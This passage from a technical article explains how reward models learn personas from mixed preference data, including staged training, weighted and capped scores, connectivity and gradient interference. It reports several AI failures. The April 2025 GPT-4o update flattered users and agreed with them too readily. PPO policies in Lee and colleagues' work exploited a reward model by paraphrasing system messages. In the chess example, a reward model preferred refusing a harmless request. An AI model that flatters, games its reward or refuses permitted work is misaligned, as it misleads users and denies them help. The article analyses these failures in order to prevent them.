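where the margin m is larger when the annotator expressed a stronger preference. The reward model must then put a wider gap between a good answer and a terrible one than between two similar answers. In a persona blend, a margin would let an annotator who finds a joke appalling count for more than one who finds it slightly misplaced. Applied to trait-only pairs, however, a large margin would only make the reward rise more steeply with the trait.

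### General pairs first, persona pairs second

Staged training suits developers who have many general preference pairs and few persona pairs. Cheng and colleagues trained LLaMA 7B, an early open language model, for one pass over general preference data and then one pass over the pairs for one of their four fields. The business and academic roles were professional, but the other two came close to full personas. ChatGPT wrote the literary answers as a charming poet and the entertainment answers as a witty talk show host.

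They compared no general stage with two versions of it. The smaller version used only Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness pairs. The larger one added WebGPT, a set of comparisons between answers to questions, and GPT-4-LLM, in which GPT-4 had scored answers from several models. Accuracy on held-out persona pairs was as follows:

| General stage | Academia | Business | Entertainment | Literature and art | Average |
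|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.9% | 72.3% | 85.3% | 80.1% | 77.9% |
| Anthropic's pairs | 80.9% | 78.2% | 88.3% | 84.9% | 83.1% |
| All general pairs | 81.4% | 76.0% | 87.6% | 83.6% | 82.2% |

General pairs thus improved the reward model's recognition of personas, even though they contain no information about poets or talk show hosts. The model presumably learned from them the basic skill of comparing two answers, so it had less to learn from the persona pairs. The gain was 7 points for the academic role and only 3 for the talk show host, whose manner was probably easy to recognise from the start.

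The persona stage reduced accuracy on Anthropic's general pairs. The reduction was smaller when the general stage had used all the general data, but persona accuracy was then about one point lower. The amount of data may not be the only reason for the smaller reduction. GPT-4-LLM uses the same pool of instructions from which Cheng and colleagues drew their persona questions, so the larger general stage included quality judgements on prompts like those in the persona data. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of these similar prompts from the effect of having more pairs.

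Cheng and colleagues also tried a second training signal. A reward model can keep its original layer for predicting words alongside the new layer that outputs a score, and both can train at once:

loss = Bradley–Terry loss + μ · language-modelling loss on the chosen answer

The added term trains the network to predict the chosen answer word by word. Both layers use the same internal features, so this probably makes the network less likely to discard all but the few features that identify the persona. With μ = 1 in the persona stage, the reward model kept more of its general accuracy but got noticeably worse at the persona. With μ = 0.1, it still kept much of its general accuracy, and average persona accuracy was 82.9%, compared with 83.1% without the extra term. The general accuracy results are shown only as curves, without summary figures, so it is hard to say how many points of general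 accuracy the method preserves.

The choice of starting model also mattered. Alpaca, a version of LLaMA already fine-tuned to follow instructions, lost general accuracy faster during the persona stage and averaged 80.4% on the personas after the same general stage. Cheng and colleagues suspect that Alpaca had overfitted to its fine-tuning data. Meta, by contrast, started from chat models so that its reward models would have the same knowledge as the policy and be less likely to reward invented facts. Neither result settles which starting point is better for a modern model.

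### What the order of the stages does

The earlier toy model, with a trait weight w and a quality weight v, helps explain the loss of general accuracy. Suppose the general pairs include some that compare quality and others in which annotators mildly dislike the trait, with the same rates as before. A general stage run to completion gives v = 1.1 and w = −0.85. A persona stage with 90% agreement then moves w to 2.2, the same value it would reach without the general stage. The quality weight stays at 1.1 because the persona pairs don't differ in quality.

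The reward model therefore keeps the annotators' preference for quality but loses their dislike of the trait. With the stages reversed, w ends at −0.85 and the reward no longer favors the persona. Pooling equal amounts of both kinds of trait comparison gives w = 0.41. Order matters this much only when the two sources conflict on the trait and each stage runs to completion. In practice, developers stop early, and *Llama 2* reports that training for more than one pass over the data can cause overfitting, so both stages usually still influence the reward.

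A real network also differs from the toy model because it uses shared features to score trait and quality. Changes that help it recognise a talk show host can make it worse at scoring accuracy or clarity. This would explain the losses on general pairs that Cheng and colleagues found, and why it helps to add a language-modelling term that limits changes to the shared features.

These results all measure the reward model's accuracy. Cheng and colleagues did not use their reward models to train a policy, so their results don't show whether a persona learned in a second stage stays moderate under optimisation. The toy model gives some reason for concern, because the persona pairs come last and contain nothing that limits the trait.

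### Persona pairs first, general pairs second

In *Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) used the reverse order for Janus, a family of 7-billion-parameter models. They wanted a model that could adopt any style a system message described. GPT-4 Turbo wrote three system messages for each of about 66,000 instructions, with an answer to suit each message. One message might ask for a playful tone and simple vocabulary, and another for an expert's technical detail.

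To make a preference pair, they picked one of the three system messages, marked its answer as chosen, and marked an answer written for one of the other two as rejected. This avoids an important weakness of ordinary persona data. The same model wrote both answers, each in a carefully specified style, so a reward model has to use the system message to identify the chosen answer and can't succeed by always preferring the more playful one.

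But the design creates a new shortcut. An answer that repeats the wording of a system message almost certainly belongs to that message, so a reward model can identify the right answer by checking for repeated wording. Lee and colleagues report that their reward model came to favour answers that directly paraphrased the system message. They noticed this when they used versions of the reward model to train policies with PPO.

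To address this, they added a second stage of training on general preference data: 72% from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness set, 14% from OASST1 (a public collection of assistant conversations), and 14% from WebGPT. They report that this prevented the paraphrasing, but they don't give figures for how often it happened before or after. The claim is therefore an informal observation, though it comes from actual reinforcement learning runs, which few studies of persona reward models include.

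It is also unclear why the remedy worked. The general pairs were not built to compare a paraphrase of the system message with an answer that follows it well, so they probably didn't teach the reward model that distinction. They may have raised the reward for useful content until it outweighed the reward for paraphrasing. They may also have weakened the influence of the system message, which would make the reward model worse at its original task. Comparing the reward model before and after the general stage, on pairs where both answers suit the system message and only one paraphrases it, would help to decide between these explanations.

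Lee and colleagues reported results only for the finished reward model. They drew 64 answers to each test prompt, kept the one the reward model scored highest, and had GPT-4 Turbo grade how well it followed the system message on a scale from 1 to 5. This selection raised the average grade from 4.14 to 4.28 for one Janus model and from 4.24 to 4.31 for another that had also been trained with DPO. So the reward model could still pick out answers that followed the system message well after the general stage.

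However, choosing the best of 64 answers is a mild test. It moves the output about 3.2 nats from the starting policy, and reinforcement learning often moves it much further. The paraphrasing appeared under PPO, so this test may not optimize hard enough to reveal any that remains.

### Ordering the stages by label quality

Developers can also order the stages by how reliable the labels are. They might begin with millions of pairs labelled by other models and finish with a much smaller set that people have checked. Persona pairs could appear in both stages, with cheap ones early and carefully chosen ones at the end.

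In such a recipe, each label can be a probability instead of a simple choice. With a target probability p, the loss for a pair is

loss = −p · log σ(Δ) − (1 − p) · log σ(−Δ)

where Δ is the score of the first answer minus the score of the second. As with noisy labels, the best gap is finite. A target of 0.999 for a very reliable label asks for a gap of 6.9 points, and a target of 0.5 for a tie asks for no gap.

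Tied pairs would be particularly useful for a persona. Ordinary pipelines discard them because neither answer won, but a tie between a warm answer and a very warm one is evidence that extra warmth has no value beyond that point. If the reward function rises by 2.2 points between the two levels, its loss on a tied pair is 1.21, compared with 0.69 for a function that stays flat. Keeping such ties could teach a reward model where to level off, even if no one disliked the warmer answer. To make the reward fall, developers would still need pairs in which the very warm answer loses.

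### Adding separate scores

Training a general reward model and a trait reward model separately keeps the trait from disturbing general judgement. The policy then maximises a weighted sum:

R = r_general + α · r_trait

The weight α is easy to adjust because changing it doesn't require training new reward models. With the toy model's earlier values (w = 2.2, v = 1.1 and a quality loss of t²/4 at trait level t), the best trait level is 2αw/v, or 4α. A developer who wants level 1 can set α to 0.25.

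This works only if the general model penalises the damage that an extreme persona causes. It also depends on the scales of the two scores. More consistent persona labels give the trait score a steeper slope, as in the pooled case, so α = 1 does not give the two scores equal influence.

A common correction is to subtract each score's average and divide by its standard deviation. This puts the scores on a similar scale at the start, but repeatedly recalculating the standard deviation during training can increase the pressure towards a trait the policy already has plenty of. For example, as a policy becomes uniformly warm, its answers differ less in warmth and the standard deviation of the warmth score falls. If it falls to a quarter of its original value, each remaining difference in warmth counts four times as much.

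In *Personalized Soups*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023) ran into the scaling problem when they combined rewards for several styles. They used six preferences in three opposed pairs: simple or expert, concise or informative, and friendly or unfriendly. A user picks one from each pair, which gives eight combinations. GPT-4 labeled each pair of answers according to a single preference.

One of their methods trained a policy on the average of three scores, one for each preference. A single reward model scored each answer three times, with a different preference in its prompt each time. This worked better than using separate reward models, and they suspect the reason is that scores from different models are hard to normalise. The single model's scores at least came from the same network and output layer.

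Training their reward model only on pairs of answers that both aimed at the preference, as they had first planned, made reinforcement learning less robust. They therefore added a neutral answer and one that went against the preference, and trained the model to rank the intended style above neutral and neutral above the opposite style. The model now learns from several levels of the trait. But every comparison still favours more of the trait, except GPT-4's choice between the two answers in the intended style, so the added answers don't make the reward peak at a particular level of the trait.

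### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

A weighted sum can also fail after working well for a long time. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company withdrew it within days. OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

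Users' ratings are general feedback, and none of the signals in this account was a trait reward for flattery. A thumbs-down often identifies a real fault, but people sometimes rate an answer highly because it agrees with them, so the ratings included a preference for sycophancy that the primary signal had to outweigh.

Changing only the weights on the two signals can turn a penalty for sycophancy into a reward. OpenAI's account doesn't give the real weights, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the primary signal lowers the reward by 1 point for each unit of sycophancy, user ratings raise it by 2 points, and the weights add up to one. With 20% of the weight on ratings, each unit of sycophancy lowers the combined reward by 0.4 points. With 40% on ratings, it raises the combined reward by 0.2 points. The effect changes from negative to positive when the weight on ratings passes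 one third.

OpenAI also reported that its offline evaluations and small-scale user tests looked good, though some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. Its launch process included no specific evaluation for sycophancy. The user tests were unlikely to expose sycophancy because they relied on much the same kind of approval as the new signal. A developer who adds a persona reward to an existing sum of rewards risks a similar failure, since the new reward can weaken the influence of signals that were restraining an unrelated habit.

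### Capping the trait score

If a reward model scores answers higher the more of a trait they show, capping that single score never makes a moderate answer rank above an excessive one. A smooth cap, which compresses high scores but keeps them in order, leaves the ranking unchanged. A hard cap, which replaces every score above a limit with the limit itself, produces ties at the top, so choosing the highest-scoring of several answers would mean choosing at random among the tied ones.

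Once another score is added, the cap changes which answer wins. Take three answers with trait levels of 0, 1 and 3, and suppose the general reward model thinks the last one is much worse than the others:

| Answer | General score | Trait score | Sum | Trait score capped at 2.2 | Sum with cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Warm | 1.0 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| Gushing | −2.0 | 6.6 | 4.6 | 2.2 | 0.2 |

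Without a cap on the trait score, the gushing answer scores higher overall because its trait score outweighs its low general score. A cap gives the warm and gushing answers equal credit for warmth, so the general score decides between them. If the general model scored both equally, they would tie and nothing would keep the policy at the warm level.

The KL penalty can act as that second score. A hard cap at level 1 turns the rising reward function into the flat one from the earlier table, which reduces the average trait strength from 4.4 to about 1.3 at β = 0.5. So a cap can restrain reinforcement learning even with a single reward model, because it removes the extra reward for moving further from the starting model. It does not change how the reward model scores excessive answers.

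A fixed cap can take effect at different trait levels on different prompts, because Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero point. If the reward model adds 2 points to every answer about cooking, a cap of 2.2 takes effect at a trait level of 0.09. If it subtracts 2 points from every answer about grief, the same cap takes effect at 1.9. A developer can reduce this problem by first subtracting the score of the starting model's answer to each prompt, so that the cap applies to the improvement over that answer.

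### Thresholds and constraints

Meta used a threshold to join its two reward models. With both scores on a scale from 0 to 1, the rule in *Llama 2* was:

- If Meta had tagged the prompt as likely to elicit an unsafe answer, or if the safety score was below 0.15, use the safety score.
- Otherwise, use the helpfulness score.

Meta then converted the result back to an unbounded scale, normalised it and subtracted a KL penalty. On ordinary prompts, once a response passed the safety threshold, making it safer did not increase the reward, so training could focus on helpfulness. On tagged prompts, only the safety score counted, so the policy could keep raising its reward by becoming more cautious.

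The threshold was a fairly rough filter. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the answers it flagged were unsafe, but it flagged only 55% of all unsafe answers. Switching between scores can also give an unsafe answer a higher reward than a safe one. On an untagged prompt, an answer with a safety score of 0.14 receives a reward of 0.14, while a perfectly safe answer with a helpfulness score of 0.10 receives only 0.10. Such cases may be rare, but a rule that switches scores should be checked for them.

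The same idea could keep training from strengthening a persona beyond a sufficient level. The policy would receive the persona score until that score reached a threshold, and the general score above it. A developer would need to add a constant to the general score so that passing the threshold never lowers the reward.

A constraint achieves something similar without the sudden switch. The developer maximises the general score while requiring the average trait score to reach a target c. Unlike a fixed α, the weight on the trait score changes during training, rising while the average is below c and falling towards zero while it is above. Because the target applies only to the average, a policy could in principle meet it with some answers that show too little of the trait and others that show too much. The general score discourages this if it penalises excess increasingly heavily.

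The result depends on which score the developer maximises. Suppose the roles are reversed, so the policy maximises the persona while losing at most one unit of quality. In the toy model, where trait level t lowers quality by t²/4 units, the policy will go to level 2 and lose the full unit. If general quality is only a minimum standard, the policy therefore tends to give up all the quality above that standard to strengthen the persona.

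### Merging policies

Jang and colleagues mainly proposed combining trained policies and keeping the scores separate. They trained one policy for each preference, using that preference's own reward. When a user asked for a combination such as simple, concise and friendly answers, they averaged the parameters of the three matching policies to make a new policy, the "soup" in the paper's title.

They compared the soup with five alternatives, including the policy trained on averaged scores, ordinary RLHF for general quality, and the starting model with the preferences written into its prompt. The test used 50 questions and all eight combinations of preferences, and a method won a comparison if it did better on most of the user's preferences. On average, the soup won 55.2% of its comparisons according to GPT-4 and 55.3% according to human evaluators. The policy trained on averaged scores won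 52.5% according to GPT-4 and 58.7% according to human evaluators. Neither method is clearly better, and 50 questions is a small sample.

Jang and colleagues then asked GPT-4 which answers were better in general, without mentioning the preferences. Ordinary RLHF did best, while prompting alone made answers noticeably less helpful. The soup and the policy trained on averaged scores were both about as helpful as the starting model, so they gave up the improvement that general training would have provided. This is unsurprising, since none of the three scores in the average measured general helpfulness. Jang and colleagues did not test whether adding a fourth, general score would recover the improvement.

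### Comparing the costs

The cheapest procedure depends on how many personas a developer wants and how often the balance will change. Suppose there are ten personas, each with 10,000 pairs, and 90,000 general pairs. The table counts how many pairs the developer must process in training if each run makes one pass over its data:

| | Pooled | General stage, then persona stage | Separate scores |
|---|---|---|---|
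| Pairs processed for ten personas | 1,000,000 | 190,000 | 190,000 |
| Reward models needed during reinforcement learning | One | One | Two |
| To change the balance | Retrain on a new mixture | Repeat the persona stage | Change α |
| To add a persona | 100,000 pairs | 10,000 pairs | 10,000 pairs |

Putting the persona stage first, as Lee and colleagues did, removes the saving because every persona then needs its own general stage. They avoided this by training one reward model for all their system messages. Pooled training could also use one reward model for all personas if each prompt included the persona's description, which would cut its total to 190,000 pairs as well.

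Staged training can be used when the general data are private. Cheng and colleagues point out that a developer can add a persona to a finished general reward model without seeing the preference pairs it was trained on. Separate scores also work in this case, but pooling doesn't, since it needs all the data in one place.

A second reward model adds memory and computation to every step of reinforcement learning, but for a small trait model this may be minor compared with generating the answers. Retraining the policy takes more computation, because testing a new balance normally requires another reinforcement learning run, whichever procedure a developer uses. Merging policies avoids this for combinations of existing preferences. When Jang and colleagues added sassy and sarcastic styles, they trained only two new policies to cover 16 combinations, whereas they had to retrain the policy that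 used averaged scores on all 16.

Annotation costs can outweigh all of these, because every procedure still needs either preference pairs in which the rejected answer overdoes the trait or a general reward model that already gives such answers lower scores.

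## How the data mixture affects judgement on new tasks

Most of the accuracy figures so far come from held-out pairs of the same kind as the training pairs. Reinforcement learning is a harder test, because the policy answers requests of every kind, many of which resemble neither the persona data nor the general data. Adding another source of pairs tends to improve a reward model's judgement on such requests when the new source compares answers on the qualities that matter for the new task, and tends to damage it when two sources push the same parameters in opposite directions.

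### Margin and connectivity

Pukdee and colleagues trace accuracy on new pairs to two quantities, margin and connectivity. The margin is the gap between the true scores of two answers. Suppose the true gap is 2 points and the reward model's estimate is off by 1.5. The estimated gap is at least 0.5, so the model still ranks the better answer first. If the true gap were only 1 point, the same error could reverse the order. Accuracy is therefore at least the share of test pairs whose error is no larger than their true gap.

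Connectivity limits how large the errors can be. It measures whether a mistake in the scores would show up in the training comparisons. Take one prompt with several possible answers, and let e_i be the error in the score of answer i. The definition then becomes

C = min over e of [ Σ p_ij · (e_i − e_j)² ] / Var(e)

where p_ij is the share of training comparisons that pair answer i with answer j, and Var(e) is the variance of the errors across all the answers. Errors that are equal for every answer don't count, since they change no ranking. If an error can be large overall and still leave every training comparison unchanged, C is zero. The bound that Pukdee and colleagues prove on the average squared error in score gaps is proportional to 1/C.

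The earlier example with a plain, a warm and a gushing answer shows how this works:

| Plain against warm | Warm against gushing | Plain against gushing | Connectivity C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 99% | 1% | 0% | 0.04 |
| 90% | 10% | 0% | 0.44 |
| 50% | 50% | 0% | 1.5 |
| 33% | 33% | 33% | 3 |

The first row resembles typical persona data, which don't determine the gushing answer's score. Even a small share of comparisons that include this answer determines it, and raising that share from 1% to 10% increases C about tenfold.

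However, C depends only on which answers the data compare, not on which one wins. The bound assumes that the labels follow a fixed true score. If the gushing answer won all its comparisons, C in the last row would still be 3, and the reward model would efficiently learn that more warmth is always better.

Pukdee and colleagues tested the theory on artificial data with 16 possible answers and a known true score, varying how they drew the rejected answers. C was about 3.3 when every answer was equally likely to be drawn, 0.03 when nearly all the rejected answers had low scores, and 0.006 when nearly all had high scores. Trait-only data resemble the case with low-scoring rejected answers, because the ordinary answers score lowest on the trait.

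Low connectivity reliably came with low accuracy in these runs, but high connectivity didn't guarantee high accuracy. This is expected because C describes the worst error the data would fail to reveal, and a given reward model may not make that error. Pukdee and colleagues also tried choosing the rejected answers to maximise C. This improved accuracy only when the true score gaps were large. With small gaps, even modest errors reversed many rankings despite the better connectivity.

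### What the theory implies for a blend

The definition also says something about mixtures, although Pukdee and colleagues don't draw out this consequence. For a blend, the numerator of C is the weighted average of the numerators for its sources. The minimum of an average is never lower than the average of the minimums, so

C(blend) ≥ (1 − λ) · C(trait) + λ · C(general)

with λ as the weight on general data. Blending can't reduce connectivity below the weighted average of the sources, and it can raise it far above that.

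The earlier toy reward wt + vq gives an extreme case when trait pairs differ only in the trait and general pairs differ only in quality. Suppose the test pairs differ by one unit in both trait and quality, and the two differences are independent. For such test sets, Pukdee and colleagues give a version of C that replaces the variance with the average squared error on the test pairs. Either source alone has a C of 0 because it leaves one of the two weights undetermined. A blend's C is the smaller of λ and 1 − λ, which is 0.5 for an even split and 0.25 when three-quarters of the pairs are general.

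A broader data mixture can give a reward model information that neither source has by itself. But the inequality assumes that one true score explains both sets of labels. When general annotators dislike the trait and the persona labels favour it, no such score exists, and connectivity alone can't predict the result.

### A test with four preference datasets

Pukdee and colleagues also measured both quantities on real preference data. They trained a separate reward model on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets. To keep the comparison simple, they trained only a linear scoring layer on the fixed internal features of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

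HH-RLHF is Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness set, and PKU-SafeRLHF concentrates on safety. SHP uses votes on Reddit comments, and UltraFeedback covers general instructions. All four reward models faced the same test pairs from UltraFeedback, with labels from a stronger reward model in the Skywork-Reward-V2 series. The figures are averages over five runs:

| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (units of 0.0001) | Test accuracy |
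|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP had the smallest margin but beat the two sets with many safety comparisons by about four points, which Pukdee and colleagues attribute to its higher connectivity. UltraFeedback did best, with less connectivity than SHP but a much larger margin. They conclude that a reward model needs both connectivity and margin.

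Four datasets are limited evidence for a theory with two explanatory variables, and some of the figures fit the theory poorly. HH-RLHF had nearly four times the connectivity of PKU-SafeRLHF and a slightly larger margin, yet its accuracy was 0.8 points lower, a difference small enough to be noise.

UltraFeedback's reported connectivity (C) of about 0.0009 is also puzzling, because C equals 1 by definition when the training and test pairs come from the same distribution. Sampling error may dominate the estimate, since C depends on the worst direction in a feature space with thousands of dimensions. A difference in scaling could also explain the low value. The reported values of C are safer to use as a rough ranking than as measurements. UltraFeedback would probably have done well regardless of C, because its reward model was trained on the same kind of prompt as the test.

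No reward model in this test was trained on a mixture. If the estimates are sound, the inequality implies that an even blend of SHP and PKU-SafeRLHF would have a connectivity of at least 8.0 in the table's units, about nine times that of PKU-SafeRLHF alone. Training a linear layer takes little compute, so a developer could use one to check whether accuracy rises with connectivity before training a full reward model.

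### Breadth across different kinds of task

*Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) directly compares mixed and single-source data. The team built a reward model for text, images, video, audio and 3D objects by training MiniCPM-o-2.6, an open model that accepts several of these formats, with the Bradley–Terry loss. The data covered four tasks: answering in text, answering questions about images, generating images and generating video.

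They then tested it on nine tasks with 3,725 pairs labelled by people. Each test question stated a criterion for judging the two answers, and the reward model could also call a tie. Five of the nine tasks did not appear in the training data at all: answering questions about video, answering questions about audio, generating audio, generating 3D objects and editing images. The table gives average accuracy, with the averages for the five new tasks calculated from the separate results:

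| Training data | Pairs | All nine tasks | Five new tasks | Text answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0 | 46.7% | 43.9% | 61.4% |
| Text answers | 74,000 | 57.1% | 59.2% | 74.3% |
| Answers about images | 161,000 | 58.8% | 61.0% | 74.5% |
| Generated images and video | 82,000 | 57.5% | 59.1% | 52.3% |
| All of these | 317,000 | 65.4% | 66.1% | 75.3% |

The reward model trained on mixed data beat every model trained on a single source by more than six points overall and by at least five on the new tasks. Part of the advantage could come from volume, since the full set is two to four times as large as the single sources. Volume alone is an unlikely cause, though, because the model trained on 161,000 pairs about images was only 1.7 points better overall than the one trained on 74,000 text pairs. Training on a mixture cut down to 74,000 pairs would have separated the effect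 of mixing from the effect of volume.

The results for individual tasks suggest that a broad mixture helps mainly by preventing very poor performance on some tasks. Picking the best of the three single-source models for each of the nine tasks would give an average of 64.9%, only half a point below the mixed model. On image generation, video generation and image editing, the model trained on generated images and video scored 0.6 to 1.3 points higher than the mixed model.

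The idea behind connectivity also fits the pattern of which sources helped with which new tasks. Training on text pairs or on pairs about images gave 69.8% on questions about audio, while training on pairs of generated images and video gave 59.4%. On 3D objects, generated images and video gave 67.6%, and the other two sources each gave about 50%. Judging 3D objects requires recognising whether a picture matches its description, which pairs of written answers don't teach.

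Training on the wrong source could even make the reward model worse than it was before. Training on generated images and video lowered its accuracy on text answers from 61.4% to 52.3%. Jin and colleagues set the trained models' cut-off for a tie at the value that gave the highest accuracy. This should have favoured the trained models, so the comparison probably doesn't exaggerate the loss.

Another part of the ablation is more relevant to personas. About 69,500 of the training pairs came with a written preference, an instruction that GPT-4o wrote to support one of the two answers. Removing these pairs, 22% of the data, lowered overall accuracy from 65.4% to 58.7% and accuracy on text answers to 54.9%. Training on the remaining 248,000 pairs gave barely higher overall accuracy than training on the 74,000 text pairs, some of which included such instructions.

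Every test question stated a criterion, so these training pairs were also the ones most like the test. The result still suggests that training on varied personas is useful. If each prompt states the preference, as Lee and colleagues' system messages do, the reward model has to use it to predict the label. Such pairs train the model to apply a stated standard, which may carry over to personas it has never seen, whereas pairs for one fixed persona train it to recognize that persona.

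### When one source works against another

A training step that lowers the loss on one source can raise it on another. Su, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *RM-OPD*, set out the condition. Let L_d be the loss on source d, λ_d its weight in the mixture, and g_d its gradient, the direction in which a change to the parameters raises that loss fastest. A small step of size η on the mixture changes the parameters by

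−η · Σ λ_d g_d

To first order, the loss on source e changes by the dot product of this step with g_e:

change in L_e ≈ −η · ( λ_e ‖g_e‖² + Σ λ_d g_e · g_d )

where the sum runs over the other sources. The first term always lowers the loss on source e. A source d interferes when g_e · g_d is negative, meaning that the two gradients point in partly opposite directions. With only two sources and an angle θ between their gradients, the loss on e rises when

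−cos θ > λ_e ‖g_e‖ / ( λ_d ‖g_d‖ )

If both sources have the same weight and gradients of the same length, the right-hand side is 1 and the condition can't hold. Interference then slows learning on each source without reversing it. If source e makes up only a quarter of the mixture and the gradients are still the same length, an angle of about 110 degrees between them is enough to make the loss on source e rise.

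The condition is easy to apply to a Bradley–Terry reward model with a linear scoring layer. The gradient for one pair is

−( 1 − σ(Δ) ) · δ

where Δ is the current score gap and δ is the difference between the features of the chosen and rejected answers. Two pairs interfere only if their feature differences point in partly opposite directions. Pairs that differ in unrelated features have perpendicular gradients and leave each other alone, which is why the trait weight and the quality weight came out independently in the earlier toy model.

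Suppose the chosen answer in a general pair is one unit better but one unit less warm. Its feature difference is (−1, 1) in warmth and quality, against (1, 0) for a persona pair. When both weights start at zero and the two sources have equal weight, their effects on the warmth weight cancel, so the first training step leaves the persona loss unchanged. If general pairs make up more than half the mixture, that step raises the persona loss.

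For a persona, some of this interference is useful because it limits the trait weight. Persona pairs also affect training less as their score gap Δ grows. At a gap of 3 points, the factor 1 − σ(Δ) is 0.05, a tenth of its starting value. Easy persona pairs therefore influence the model mostly early in training, while difficult general pairs continue to influence it later.

### Mathematics, code and safety in one judge

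Su and colleagues studied interference in a generative reward model, which reads two answers, writes a critique and names the better one. They trained it by reinforcement learning, with a reward that depended mainly on whether it named the correct answer. The training pool had about 74,000 pairs, split almost evenly between mathematics, code and safety.

The first evidence comes from RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. After DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was trained on mathematics, its accuracy on the safety questions fell from 71.9% to 68.9%. Its accuracy on mathematics was 96.4% after this training, but only 94.0% when the training data also included code, and 92.6% when it included safety as well. Each stage seems to be a new run on a larger pool of data rather than further training of the same model, because the final figures match those of the model trained on all three subjects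 together.

The fall in safety accuracy came from narrow training, since the pool contained only mathematics at that point. Adding safety pairs later raised safety accuracy to 82.2%. Mixing did lower mathematics accuracy, but the effect was small and so was the test. The drop after adding code amounts to 11 of the 447 RewardBench mathematics questions in this evaluation.

Averages over four benchmarks for each subject give a steadier picture:

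| Reward model | Mathematics | Code | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 73.7% | 62.9% | 59.9% |
| Trained on mathematics | 83.9% | 68.6% | 56.3% |
| Trained on mathematics and code | 84.7% | 70.5% | 55.7% |
| Trained on all three | 81.8% | 71.8% | 75.2% |
| Separate specialist for each subject | 86.9% | 74.1% | 76.4% |
| Distilled from the specialists | 86.0% | 73.9% | 78.6% |

On this wider measure, adding code data slightly improved judgement of mathematics. Safety data was the only addition that reduced it, by about three points. This may be because checking a proof takes similar skills to checking a program, but different ones from judging whether a request is dangerous.

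It's unclear how much of the three points is due to conflicting gradients. Su and colleagues derive the condition but don't report measuring the angles between gradients. Adding subjects also reduces the share of each batch that is about mathematics, so the model may have been trained on less of it. In the table, the specialist and the model in the second row both seem to have been trained on mathematics alone, yet their accuracy on mathematics differs by 3.0 points. Differences in training settings, or chance, may therefore matter as much as the interference.

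In one example of what interference might look like, a user asks for the best way of "destroying" an opponent in chess. One answer declines and talks about sportsmanship, and the other advises controlling the centre, developing pieces and attacking. The model trained on all three subjects preferred the refusal because it treated the word "destroy" as a sign of bad intent. This example is hand-picked, but a gentle persona could cause the same kind of error if the reward model learned to favour soothing answers whenever a message contained a harsh word.

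### Distilling specialists into one reward model

To avoid the conflict, Su and colleagues trained one specialist model per subject, then used all three to train a single student. The student writes its own critique of a pair, and the specialist for that subject scores each token by how likely the specialist would have been to write it. Each critique therefore gets detailed feedback from one consistent standard. The student still trains on a mixture, so its gradients can still conflict, but it no longer has to learn from a single right-or-wrong signal that doesn't show which part of a critique went wrong.

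Across 16 tests, the distilled student averaged 76.1%, compared with 72.7% for the model trained on the pooled data and 75.1% for the specialists, each tested on its own subject. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the starting model, the student averaged 75.4%, the pooled model 71.5%, and the specialists 77.4%. Distillation recovered most of the performance lost by pooling, but the claim that a student can surpass its teachers holds on average for only one of the two starting models.

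Part of this gain comes from written grading criteria rather than from keeping the subjects apart. The specialists received these criteria, such as a reminder to solve a mathematics problem before comparing the answers, while they scored the student's critiques. The criteria account for 1.7 of the 3.3 points by which the student beat the pooled model on the benchmarks in the table above.

The balance between subjects also affected accuracy. The researchers drew equal numbers of prompts from each subject, but critiques of mathematics were much longer, so mathematics supplied 63% of the tokens, code 22% and safety 15%. When they weighted every token equally, accuracy fell by 3.4 points on code and 2.5 on safety, and mathematics gained almost nothing. An ordinary Bradley–Terry loss avoids this imbalance because it counts each pair once, regardless of length. A developer who uses a generative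 judge for a persona would need to check the mixture ratio in tokens as well as in pairs.

Su and colleagues also tested tasks outside the three subjects, including the kinds of request where a persona matters most. On ordinary chat, the pooled model scored 58.1%, slightly below the untrained starting model's 59.4%, and the distilled student scored 61.0%. The student was about five points better than the pooled model at picking the best of several pieces of creative writing, but nearly three points worse at choosing between two. So training on three demanding subjects improved the judging of conversation little or not at all, and the evidence that distillation helps there is mixed.

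### The cost of tuning to individual users

The closest evidence on personas comes from research on reward models for individual users. In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) took a reward model that already performed well on safety and reasoning, trained it further on one user's preferences at a time, and measured how its RewardBench scores changed. They call any drop in these scores a "personalization tax".

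They used three datasets. The first, P-SOUPS, comes from Jang and colleagues' work on opposing styles, such as friendly and unfriendly, and has six simulated users. Training on one of these users is similar to training on trait-only data after a general stage. The second, Personal-LLM, uses eight existing reward models as simulated users. The third contains five human annotators' choices between summaries of Reddit posts.

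| Dataset | Pairs on which any user disagreed | Agreement of each user with the majority | Loss on safety and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 100% | 51–59% | Substantial |
| Personal-LLM | 87% | 33–93% | Substantial |
| Reddit summaries | 49% | 81–87% | Little |

Safety and reasoning scores fell by up to 20% with the two datasets where training also made the reward model much better at predicting the user's choices. With the Reddit summaries, neither the model's accuracy in predicting those choices nor its general scores changed much. The loss Cheng and colleagues saw on general pairs after their persona stage therefore extends to safety and reasoning, at least for some preferences.

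Narrow prompts don't fully explain the damage, because the Reddit dataset covers a single task, summarising posts, and did the least damage. A better explanation is that its annotators mostly agreed with each other, so fitting their labels required little change to the reward model. The simulated users had stronger and perfectly consistent preferences, which would produce larger updates. Human preferences are less consistent, so training on data from real users with unusual tastes might do less damage than was measured here, but persona data written by a language model share the simulated users' consistency.

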